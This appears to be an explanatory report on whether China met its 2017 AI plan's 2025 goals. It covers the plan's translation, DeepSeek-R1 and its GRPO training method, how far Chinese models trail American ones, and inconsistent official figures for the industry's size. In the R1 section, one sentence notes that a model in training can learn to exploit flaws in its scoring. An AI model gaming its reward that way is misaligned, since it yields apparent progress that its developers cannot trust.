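# China's 2017 AI plan and its goals for 2025: breakthroughs, industry size and AI laws

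## What the plan promised for 2025 and how each promise can be tested

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan) is China's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) up to 2030. The State Council, China's cabinet, completed it on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July as document No. 35 of 2017. It covers research, industry, public services, defence, training and regulation, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The 2025 goals were due by the end of that year.

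Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, presented the plan to the press on 21 July 2017 and called it China's first systematic document on AI. In the transcript from the State Council Information Office (2017), he said the plan began with a proposal from a group of senior scientists in July 2016. His ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then drafted the plan with help from several hundred experts. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership body, approved it before release.

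In three steps, Chinese AI was to catch up with the best work abroad, then lead in some areas, then lead overall, while the industry grew and AI laws became more complete. The wording below follows the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, and the Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017).

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
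| Technology and applications | In step with the advanced world level | Some at a world-leading level | World-leading overall |
| Core AI industry | Above RMB 150 billion | Above RMB 400 billion | Above RMB 1 trillion |
| Related industries | Above RMB 1 trillion | Above RMB 5 trillion | Above RMB 10 trillion |
| Ethics norms and rules | Initial, in some areas | Initial system, now with laws | More complete system |

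To just reach each target, the core industry would have to grow by about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20% a year after that. Related industries would have to grow by about 38% a year to reach RMB 5 trillion in 2025, the steepest increase among the plan's targets, and by 15% a year after that.

### World leadership was the goal for 2030

China's goal of leading the world in AI was set for 2030, but some readers took the date to be 2025. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) gives 2025 in its headline and opening sentence, although it later gives 2030 as the date for China to become "a major center" of AI innovation. Anyone who relies on the headline will judge the plan's 2025 step against the 2030 goal.

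The Chinese text distinguishes the 2025 goal from the 2030 goal by using *bufen* (部分), "some" or "part of", for 2025 and *zongti* (总体), "overall", for 2030. DigiChina's English translation drops "overall" from the 2030 sentence, so the contrast is easy to miss. Li Meng kept the distinction at the briefing, describing the goals as partly world-leading by 2025 and world-leading overall by 2030. The Diplomat's *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017) also had the right year. The 2030 goal is itself slightly softer than it sounds in English, because *zhuyao* can mean "primary" or "major" and Chinese has no articles. DigiChina's "the world's primary AI innovation center" and Caixin's "a major center" are both possible readings.

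### The two goals with a number

Only two of the 2025 goals have a number, and both are hard to test because the plan doesn't define the core AI industry, related industries or what "scale" (*guimo*) measures. Caixin Global described the 2030 target as "annual revenue" and the 2025 target as "economic value", which are different quantities. Revenue counts a chip when its maker sells it and again in the price of the finished server, whereas value added counts it once.

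Li Meng came closest to a definition when a reporter asked which industries the plan covered. He listed new AI industries (such as face recognition, robots and smart vehicles), traditional sectors that AI would upgrade, and companies that would adopt AI in their own operations. He did not link any of these to the targets. The plan's own list of emerging AI industries includes new-generation smartphones and drones, and a total that counted every smartphone would be very different from one that counted only AI software and chips.

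The target for related industries is harder to test than the core target. The Chinese verb is *daidong*, to drive or pull along, so the RMB 5 trillion refers to business that AI drives in other sectors. The core target can be tested once there is a definition, but the related target also requires an estimate of cause and effect, such as how much of a carmaker's sales the driver-assistance software brought in.

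### Laws, ethics norms and safety assessment

The plan's regulatory goal for 2025 was the "initial establishment" of AI laws and regulations, ethics norms and a policy system. Anyone can test most of this goal by checking documents to see whether a rule exists, who issued it and when it took effect. "Initial" (*chubu*) sets a low standard, but one that could still be missed. The State Council had asked for initial norms and rules in some areas by 2020, and it wants a more complete system by 2030. The 2025 system should therefore cover more than a few isolated areas, but it may still have gaps.

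The phrase does not specify the legal rank of the rules. The plan uses "policies and regulations" (*zhengce fagui*) in its 2020 goal and "laws and regulations" (*falü fagui*) in its 2025 goal. Strictly, *falü* means a statute passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, so on that reading China needed at least one statute on AI. On a looser reading, binding rules from ministries and regulators, such as those of 2022 and 2023, would be enough. A later chapter of the plan suggests that the rules were meant to cover civil and criminal liability, privacy, property, accountability, and the safety of self-driving vehicles and service robots.

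The same part of the 2025 step has a goal that summaries often leave out, the "formation of AI security assessment and control capabilities". Chinese has one word for "safety" and "security", and the translators always chose "security" in the plan's chapter on supervision, as Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on fortyeridania's LessWrong forum post, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017). The goal can thus cover accidents and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and threats to the state. That chapter calls for early-warning systems, test methods for risk and interpretability (how far people can understand a system's workings), a shared test platform and safety certification. Documents can show whether these exist. The goal also requires that regulators be able to control a dangerous system, and whether they can is a matter of judgement.

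### Goals that rest on judgement

Whether China met the rest of the 2025 goals, starting with "major breakthroughs" in basic theory, depends on who judges. The State Council did not list which results would count or name anyone to decide. In the opening chapter, it admits that China lacked major original results in 2017 and lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, so a breakthrough ought to be an original result of the kind China lacked. A box in the plan lists eight areas of basic theory, which range from machine learning to brain-inspired and quantum computing. A successful product does not by itself fit that list. A major breakthrough should also be more than the "important progress" set as the goal for 2020. The State Council did not specify how many breakthroughs China needed, or in how many of the eight areas.

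The phrase "some technologies and applications" sets a much lower bar. Read literally, it requires a lead in only a couple of each. The State Council declared in the same document that China already led the world in speech and visual recognition, so by its own account it had met the technology half of this goal on the day of release. A useful test must therefore require a lead in other fields, confirmed by somebody outside the Chinese government. It must also be a real lead, since parity was the goal for 2020. For 2025 the obvious candidates are open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

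The research goals go a little further. By 2025, China was to establish an initial version of a new-generation system of AI theory and technology and achieve a breakthrough in AI that can learn autonomously. The Chinese text also includes leading research results "in many fields", a broader goal than "some technologies".

The economic goals get less attention than the two numbers, though they are bolder:

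- AI becomes the main driving force of China's industrial upgrading and economic transformation.
- The AI industry enters the high end of the global value chain, the part of production where design, key components and most of the profit sit.
- Manufacturing, medicine, cities, agriculture and national defence use AI widely.
- The building of an "intelligent society" makes positive progress.

"Main driving force" is the most demanding of these. Read literally, it requires AI to have done more for industrial upgrading than any other single cause, such as exports, electric vehicles or ordinary automation, and no standard statistic measures that. Entry into the high-end value chain is easier to test, because the plan's list of weaknesses (high-end chips, key equipment, software) shows which parts of the chain China had yet to enter. The plan sets no threshold for "widely", although surveys of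 adoption can help in judging it. "Positive progress" is so weak that almost any new service would satisfy it.

The Chinese government set more precise goals for 2020 than for 2025. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued an action plan for the first step, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives in English. By 2020, speech recognition in Chinese was to reach an average accuracy of 96%, and the best medical imaging system was to detect more than 95% of a set of common diseases with under 1% false negatives. Chips for AI in the cloud were to perform 128 trillion operations a second. Engineers could test each of these goals in a laboratory. When the action plan ended in 2020, the government folded AI into its general five-year plan instead of issuing a successor, so the 2025 goals never acquired such thresholds.

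### A target is not a forecast

Unlike most forecasters, a government that sets a target can work to meet it by spending money, changing rules and pressing companies. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, a call for research projects, opened 22 tasks expressly to carry out the 2017 plan, with about RMB 560 million of state money. Applicants for most of the tasks had to bring in matching funds, in some fields at least twice the state's share.

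The government often also publishes the figure that others use to judge it. The official total for the core industry in 2025, above RMB 1 trillion, came from a national conference on industry and information technology, as reported in Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2025). This does not make the figure false, but because no definition was fixed in 2017, officials could decide what to count after they knew the target. Outsiders also cannot tell how cautiously the State Council chose that target.

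Showing that China met a target also does not prove that the plan was the reason. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, argued that the government was taking advantage of private development that was already well under way. In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Rogier Creemers, one of the plan's translators, compared it to a "Santa's list" that gave little insight into how to achieve its items, and said it was not a moonshot because it lacked a single clear objective. But he also warned against dismissing it as a paper exercise, since officials had spent real political capital on it and would put considerable resources behind it.

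### The evaluations that the plan ordered

The last chapter of the State Council's plan calls for annual assessments, a mid-term evaluation, and adjustments based on progress and new technology. It places an implementation office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology and adds an expert committee to advise on and assess major policy. It does not specify who carries out the evaluations, and it does not require them to be published.

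Both bodies were set up within months. Triolo and Goodrich describe an office under the ministry with 15 other agencies taking part. The ministry announced the committee on 15 November 2017. It had 27 members, most of them academics and five from industry, according to *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. So the ministry helped draft the plan, housed the office that ran it and appointed the experts who were to assess policy.

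No published evaluation of the 2025 step as a whole has come to light in Chinese or English, nor has an official statement that goes through its goals one by one. An internal evaluation may well exist. The OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, an entry in its database of AI policies, lists "No" under evaluation, but it was last updated in April 2023. The closest to an official verdict is a March 2024 speech by Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. According to the summary in the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), he credited the plan with a series of fruitful measures but did not compare the results with the 2025 goals.

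In August 2025, four months before the deadline, the State Council set new goals under the name "AI Plus". SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, summarises them as adoption of new AI applications above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and an intelligent economy and society by 2035. These goals use different measures from the 2017 plan's, so they do not show whether China met its goals for 2025.

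### Cut-off date and sources

"By 2025" could mean by the start of the year or by its end. This report uses the end, the more generous reading, and judges whether China met each goal on evidence up to 31 December 2025. Later evidence, such as a law passed or a model released in 2026, can show which way China is heading but doesn't count towards meeting a goal.

Every figure also needs a named source, because published totals for the same year can differ widely. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, put the core industry at more than RMB 900 billion in 2024, a figure repeated in the Hangzhou government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025). *人工智能产业，大爆发* (Chen, March 2025), a magazine report, gives nearly RMB 600 billion for the end of 2024. The difference of about RMB 300 billion equals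 three quarters of the 2025 target.

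## Whether China made major breakthroughs and led in some fields

The goals of making major breakthroughs in basic theory and leading in some technologies and applications need different tests, because a country can lead in a technology that others invented. A few clear cases are enough to show a lead in some areas, but a major breakthrough requires new ideas that researchers elsewhere take up.

Most of the evidence on both goals comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The planners had mostly expected progress in other areas of AI.

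### The theory fields in the plan

The State Council put five fields at the head of its list of basic theory. The names are loose, but DigiChina's translation gives a fair idea of each:

- Big data intelligence: getting from data to knowledge and from knowledge to decisions.
- Cross-media intelligence: perceiving and reasoning across images, sound and language.
- Hybrid enhanced intelligence: people and machines working as one system.
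- Swarm intelligence: large groups solving problems together over the internet.
- Autonomous intelligence: coordination and control of unmanned vehicles and robots.

Advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing complete the list. It does not include large language models. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all such models, in June 2017, only a month before the State Council finished its plan. The plan does mention language understanding under big data intelligence, and natural language processing is the last of eight items in a separate list of key technologies.

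This mismatch doesn't count against China, since a breakthrough in any basic theory of AI would meet the goal, but it does make it harder to credit the planners with picking the right fields. They did choose well in listing deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a score. It appears under machine learning in the translation as "deep intensive learning", a literal rendering of the Chinese term. China's best candidate for a breakthrough is in this field.

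### What DeepSeek-R1 showed

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers usually taught models to do this with worked solutions written by people. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to reason without such solutions. *Nature* published the work in September 2025, after peer review.

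To make R1-Zero, the team began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. They gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, regardless of how it reasoned.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. It reached 86.7% when the team combined 16 attempts at each problem. The model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although the training did not directly reward it for doing so.

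R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English in the middle of an argument. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and ended it with a second round of reinforcement learning. Between these stages, it did ordinary training on about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, hardly more than R1-Zero, so the extra stages added little in mathematics. They mainly made the model better at following instructions and writing answers that people like.

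### How the training method works

DeepSeek trained both models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that its researchers had published in 2024. One round goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question (16 for R1).
2. A program scores each answer. In mathematics it compares the result with the known solution, and in coding it runs the code against tests.
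3. The program works out each answer's "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary).
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The same sum gives different results when more of the answers are right:

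| Right answers out of four | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A rare success on a hard question therefore counts for more than another success on an easy one. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

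Two brakes keep training stable. In full, training maximises the group's average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

where A is the advantage and ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. The "clip" limits ρ to a range around 1. With ε at 0.2, for example, the right answer above would bring no further gain once it had become 20% more likely. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

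GRPO saves memory and computing power mainly by dropping the second "value" model used in the older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and using the group's average reward instead. The value model predicts how much reward a half-finished answer will earn. It is usually about as large as the model being trained, and its task is hard because half a solution often gives little clue to whether the final answer will be right.

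### Is this basic theory?

Developers outside China adopted GRPO. Mistral, a French company, used a modified version for its Magistral reasoning models in June 2025, and Hugging Face, an American company that runs the main site for sharing open models, added the method to its training software. No count of users appears to be available, so the evidence for wide adoption is limited to examples. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, includes R1 in its timeline of significant models and highlights GRPO. The report overstates the advance by describing the method as needing no labelled data. DeepSeek did not need human-written reasoning, but it still needed questions with known answers or tests.

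The main argument against calling R1 a breakthrough in theory is that it owes much to earlier foreign work. GRPO is a simplification of PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. Google researchers popularised written-out reasoning steps in 2022. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained to reason by reinforcement learning, on 12 September 2024. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 matched the best public closed models of 130 days earlier, which was the day o1-preview came out. But OpenAI had kept its training method secret, while DeepSeek published a working one that others could build on.

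R1-Zero was also not entirely self-taught, which matters for the plan's goal of AI that learns autonomously. It learned by itself which of its attempts worked, but much of the material it drew on came from people and other models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's training text contained many examples of reasoning, and that some web pages in it carried answers from OpenAI's models, though they say they did not add these on purpose.

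The result is also experimental. It shows that rewarding checkable answers can greatly improve reasoning, but it doesn't provide a theory of why. The method works best where a program can check the answer. For writing and similar tasks, DeepSeek had to use other models to score the answers, and a model in training can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of improving.

Industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues make a different complaint in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), writing that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. Even if that is true, it is an objection to R1 as a product. The ideas behind R1 can still matter through the models that others build with them.

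Whether R1 counts as a breakthrough in "basic theory" depends on how strictly one reads the phrase. The State Council used it broadly, and its entry on machine learning asks for "efficient models" as well as learning theories. On that reading, R1 is a breakthrough in one of the eight areas. On a stricter reading, which requires a new principle that explains how learning works, R1 falls short. The Chinese phrase for "breakthroughs" does not mark number, although the English plural suggests that China needed more than one.

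### How far Chinese models were behind

American models were still ahead overall at the end of 2025. How far ahead depends on the measure.

The gap is smallest on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI found that in February 2025 R1 scored 1,400 points on Arena and the best American model scored 1,405. The gap then varied between almost nothing and a few per cent, and was 39 points in March 2026, the closest dated figure to the deadline. By the usual formula for such scores, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Arena is an imperfect test of ability because voters judge whether they like an answer and developers can tune models to the site.

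Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found a much clearer American lead. In its data up to December 2025, Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. Every model at the top of the index in that period was American. The best Chinese models scored about 145 in late 2025, against 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. None had scored higher than OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier.

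The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost all of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025. The American model's lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI has an obvious interest in the outcome, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". But Epoch AI also found that American models were ahead, and CAISI has published results that favour China too.

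Some of those results are in CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, with OpenAI's closed GPT-5 and open-weight gpt-oss for comparison.

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
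| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.3 |
| Science (GPQA) | 83.8 | 86.9 | 71.2 |
| Software (SWE-bench Verified) | 56.2 | 63.0 | 42.6 |
| Hacking (CVE-Bench) | 50.5 | 65.6 | 42.2 |
| Hacking (Cybench) | 40.0 | 73.5 | 49.5 |

Kimi scored higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test but was far behind it in hacking. GPT-5 was released in August, and by December OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released stronger models, so the American lead was larger than the table shows.

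### A lead in open-weight models

China's best claim to a lead is in open-weight models, and the comparison with gpt-oss supports it. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven of CAISI's eight tests, all but Cybench. Epoch AI likewise rated the best Chinese open-weight models about five points above gpt-oss, and noted that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the top American ones are closed. By the end of 2025, two American evaluators had thus found Chinese companies ahead in open-weight models, which many developers use. China led in this category partly because the strongest American companies chose to keep their best models closed, but the goal was to lead in some technologies, whatever the reason.

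The evidence on downloads is more mixed. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. But CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's first-month downloads on Hugging Face were only 10% of R1's and less than 5% of gpt-oss's, which means that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1. These figures cover individual models rather than China's share of all downloads, so they show fast growth but not a lead.

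### Robots and driverless taxis

China's clearest lead in an application is in robotics. It accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, which takes the figure from Stanford's AI Index. However, the figure measures the use of robots and does not show who made them or designed their software. Many factory robots also repeat fixed movements and need little AI.

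Driverless taxis depend much more on AI, and China was among the leaders in that field, though probably not first. Stanford HAI reported that Apollo Go, the service of the Chinese company Baidu, completed 11 million fully driverless rides in 2025, up 175% in a year, while its American rival Waymo reached about 450,000 rides a week. Apollo Go's total averages about 210,000 a week. The comparison isn't exact, because Apollo Go's figure is an average over the year and Waymo's is a level it reached during the year.

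In 2017 the State Council ranked China second in the world for AI papers and patents. China now leads in both, according to Fortune (2026). But American patents still receive more than half of the citations from later patents, according to ciw.news, so China leads more in volume than in influence.

### Chips and the high end of the value chain

Chinese companies' dependence on foreign chips weakens the case that China's AI industry entered "the global high-end value chain" by 2025. Even DeepSeek trained R1 on chips from Nvidia, an American company.

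According to Epoch AI, US export controls on chipmaking machines make it more expensive for China to produce chips in the numbers that training requires, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's. It therefore expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, and to use Chinese ones at extra cost when Western ones were unavailable.

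The shortage shows in both spending and hardware. In 2025, the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

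China met part of the goal, which was to "enter" the high end of the global value chain, a lower bar than to "lead" it. Its companies design models close to the best in the world, and Huawei designs its own AI chips. But China had not caught up in advanced chips or the machines that make them, both of which the State Council had singled out.

### Eric Schmidt's forecast

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020 and be ahead by 2025. He attributed these dates to the Chinese government, but the State Council's goal for 2025 was to lead in only some fields.

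He was wrong on both dates. The first Chinese model to pass OpenAI's GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index came out in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4, and no Chinese model had reached the top of the index by the end of 2025. His forecast holds for open-weight models and the number of factory robots, but he was talking about AI as a whole.

### After the deadline: late 2026

The gap remained in late 2026. On 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models by Raschka's calculation, and about three months ahead of the best American open-weight model. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the best open-weight model, also Chinese, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October. The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months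 behind, whereas the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report suggested about two. The gap in chips was far wider. Somala and Bye (2026) estimated in September, in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, that Huawei was on course to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

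## Whether the industry reached the target size

By the official count, China's core AI industry passed the 2025 target of RMB 400 billion by June 2022, three and a half years early, and was about three times the target by the end of 2025. But there is no published definition of what that count includes, and private analysts who count more narrowly expected the industry to miss the target.

### The official figures

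Xiao Yaqing, then head of MIIT, announced a total above RMB 400 billion at a conference in Tianjin, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). He did not say which year it covered or what it included. Eight months later Ren Aiguang, another MIIT official, gave a total above RMB 500 billion. Global Times' *Nation's AI revenues reaching $71.8 billion last year* (2023) dates that total to 2022 in its headline.

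The later figures come from CAICT, MIIT's research institute. TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025) gives CAICT's estimate for 2024, and Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) gives CAICT's mid-December forecast for 2025. MIIT's current minister, Li Lecheng, later gave the same number as the result for the year, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026).

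| Announced | Core AI industry | Year covered | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Above RMB 400 billion | Not stated | MIIT |
| February 2023 | Above RMB 500 billion | 2022 | MIIT |
| October 2025 | RMB 907.9 billion | 2024 | CAICT |
| December 2025 | Above RMB 1.2 trillion | 2025 (forecast) | CAICT |
| March 2026 | Above RMB 1.2 trillion | 2025 | MIIT |

Comparing any of these totals with the target requires knowing what the total includes, who compiled it, and whether it measures revenue, output or value added. Growth between two years is meaningful only if both figures come from the same series.

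### How much of a phone is AI?

The official guide to AI standards, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), divides the industry into four layers, from bottom to top: the foundation (computing power, algorithms and data), frameworks (software for building models), models, and applications in particular industries. CAICT combines frameworks and models into one layer.

Applications made up RMB 566.5 billion of CAICT's total for 2024, and TechNode attributes their growth to AI-powered phones, computers and connected cars. Models and frameworks, which include large language models, came to only RMB 31.5 billion.

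CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) gives the totals for 2024 and 2025 without explaining how CAICT calculated them or how much of a device's price they include. The share included can greatly change the total. Shipments of "intelligent terminals", a category that includes AI phones and computers, exceeded 100 million in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). At an assumed average price of RMB 2,500, counting the full price of 100 million devices would add RMB 250 billion to the industry's size for those six months, while counting 5% would add RMB 12.5 billion.

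China is developing a common definition of the AI industry. CAICT's January 2026 report lists two planned industry standards, one to set the industry's boundary and one to determine which companies belong to it. By August, CAICT had led the drafting of both so that statisticians and policymakers could work from the same rules, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). MIIT had already been announcing totals for the industry for four years by then.

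### Revenue or value added

TechNode describes CAICT's figures as revenue, which is probably right. Other sources use looser terms. Xinhua wrote that the industry "was valued at" RMB 1.2 trillion, and a Beijing Municipal Government headline, *Core Output Value of Beijing's AI Industry to Surpass CNY 300 Billion* (2024), calls the city's share "output value".

China's National Bureau of Statistics measures similar industries by value added. Its *Value Added of China’s Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) puts their value added in 2024 at RMB 14.1 trillion, or 10.5% of GDP. The bureau published that figure on the last day of 2025, a year after the period it covers, whereas CAICT published its AI total for 2025 before the year was over.

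If the RMB 1.2 trillion is revenue, value added would have to be at least a third of sales to reach RMB 400 billion. That would be a high share for an industry that assembles phones and servers from bought-in parts, so China may well have missed the target if it refers to value added. GDP also measures value added, so dividing RMB 1.2 trillion of revenue by China's GDP of RMB 140.2 trillion (National Bureau of Statistics of China, *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报*, 2026) gives 0.9%, but this is not AI's share of the economy.

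### A break in the series

The official figures probably come from at least two series, although they look like a single rising one. Yan (2024), in *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023*, reported a core industry of RMB 578.4 billion for 2023, up 13.9%. That implies about RMB 508 billion for 2022, which fits Ren Aiguang's figure. However, CAICT reported growth of 24% in 2024, to RMB 907.9 billion, which implies about RMB 732 billion for 2023, over RMB 150 billion more than Yan's figure.

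Estimates for 2024 differ even more:

| Source | Core AI industry in 2024 |
|---|---|
| iResearch, a private research firm | RMB 269.7 billion |
| Chen | Nearly RMB 600 billion |
| CCID, another research institute under MIIT | Above RMB 700 billion |
| CAICT | RMB 907.9 billion |

The CCID figure comes from Global Times' *What does China’s $96b AI industry mean for the world?* (2025). It is about 21% higher than Yan's figure for 2023, so it would continue the older series fairly well. Chen's figure appears to be the 2023 total with a later date.

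The China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes the country's main internet statistics, also gave a total above RMB 700 billion, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025). This figure may not be independent, since both reports use almost the same wording to describe growth above 20% for several years running. That growth rate also conflicts with Yan's 13.9% for 2023.

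Comparing MIIT's 2022 figure with CAICT's 2024 figure gives growth of roughly 80% in two years. The older series gives about 40%.

Reports of forecasts also mix different data series. The Global Times article that reported RMB 500 billion for 2022 also quoted a forecast, credited to CCID, that the industry would grow by 24.8% a year and exceed RMB 600 billion in 2026. At that rate, RMB 500 billion in 2022 would become RMB 1.2 trillion by 2026. The forecast matches a much smaller series from iResearch, which started from about RMB 200 billion in 2021.

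Sources can also give different dates for the same figure. CCID's *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026) cites MIIT as saying that the core industry was above RMB 900 billion "as of September 2025", whereas CAICT gives that amount for 2024.

### The city figures don't add up

Beijing's core AI industry was worth nearly RMB 350 billion in 2024, half of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025). This implies a national total of about RMB 700 billion, which matches CCID's figure and is about RMB 200 billion below CAICT's.

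Shanghai's AI industry grew by more than 30% in 2025 to over RMB 550 billion, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026), so it was worth roughly RMB 420 billion in 2024. Beijing and Shanghai together would then have had about RMB 770 billion that year, which is more than CCID's total for the whole country and 85% of CAICT's. Even CAICT's total would leave very little for Guangdong, home of Huawei and Tencent, or Zhejiang, home of Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the cities and the national institutes must be counting different things.

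City governments also set their own targets. In December 2021 Shanghai set a target of RMB 400 billion for its AI industry by 2025, the same as the State Council's target for all of China. Beijing announced in December 2024 that it would reach a goal of its three-year AI plan a year early, with an industry above RMB 300 billion. Six months later it raised the figure to nearly RMB 350 billion. Its target for 2026 is more than RMB 550 billion, according to the municipal government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026).

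### The target without applications

CAICT's figure of "above RMB 1.2 trillion" for 2025 is a minimum, which makes it consistent with the 40% growth the institute reported. Growth from the RMB 907.9 billion it published for 2024 to exactly RMB 1.2 trillion would be only 32%. Applying CAICT's growth rate for each layer to its 2024 figures gives a 2025 total of about RMB 1.27 trillion, which is 40% more than in 2024.

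The table shows the industry's size without phones, cars and other applications. The 2024 figure is CAICT's estimate, and the figures for the other two years follow from the same CAICT growth rates.

| RMB billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 201 | 310 | 493 |
| Models and frameworks | 27 | 32 | 91 |
| Applications | 501 | 567 | 691 |
| Total | 729 | 908 | 1,275 |
| Total without applications | 228 | 341 | 584 |

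Even without applications, the industry exceeded the RMB 400 billion target in 2025. CAICT put applications at 55% of that year's RMB 1.2 trillion total, which leaves RMB 540 billion. On this narrower definition, though, China reached the target only in the final year.

This check removes the most doubtful part of the total but still relies on CAICT for the rest. If CAICT overcounted the other layers by more than about a third, the result would fall below the target. Overcounting is a real risk in the foundation layer, where revenue can include the same chip more than once. Server revenue also includes the cost of any imported chips.

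### What private analysts counted

iResearch has published estimates of China's AI industry for years, and they are much lower than the official ones. iResearch's *2021年中国人工智能产业研究报告（Ⅳ）* (2022) put the core industry at RMB 199.8 billion in 2021, half of what MIIT announced a few months later. Unlike MIIT, iResearch listed what it counted: computer vision, speech, conversational AI, machine learning (including self-driving), knowledge graphs, language processing and AI chips.

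According to MIIT, the industry grew by 700% between 2019 and 2022. If it stood at RMB 500 billion in 2022, it was only about RMB 63 billion in 2019. That is just over half of iResearch's RMB 115.7 billion for 2019, whereas in later years MIIT's figure is the higher one. If MIIT widened its definition over time, that would explain both gaps.

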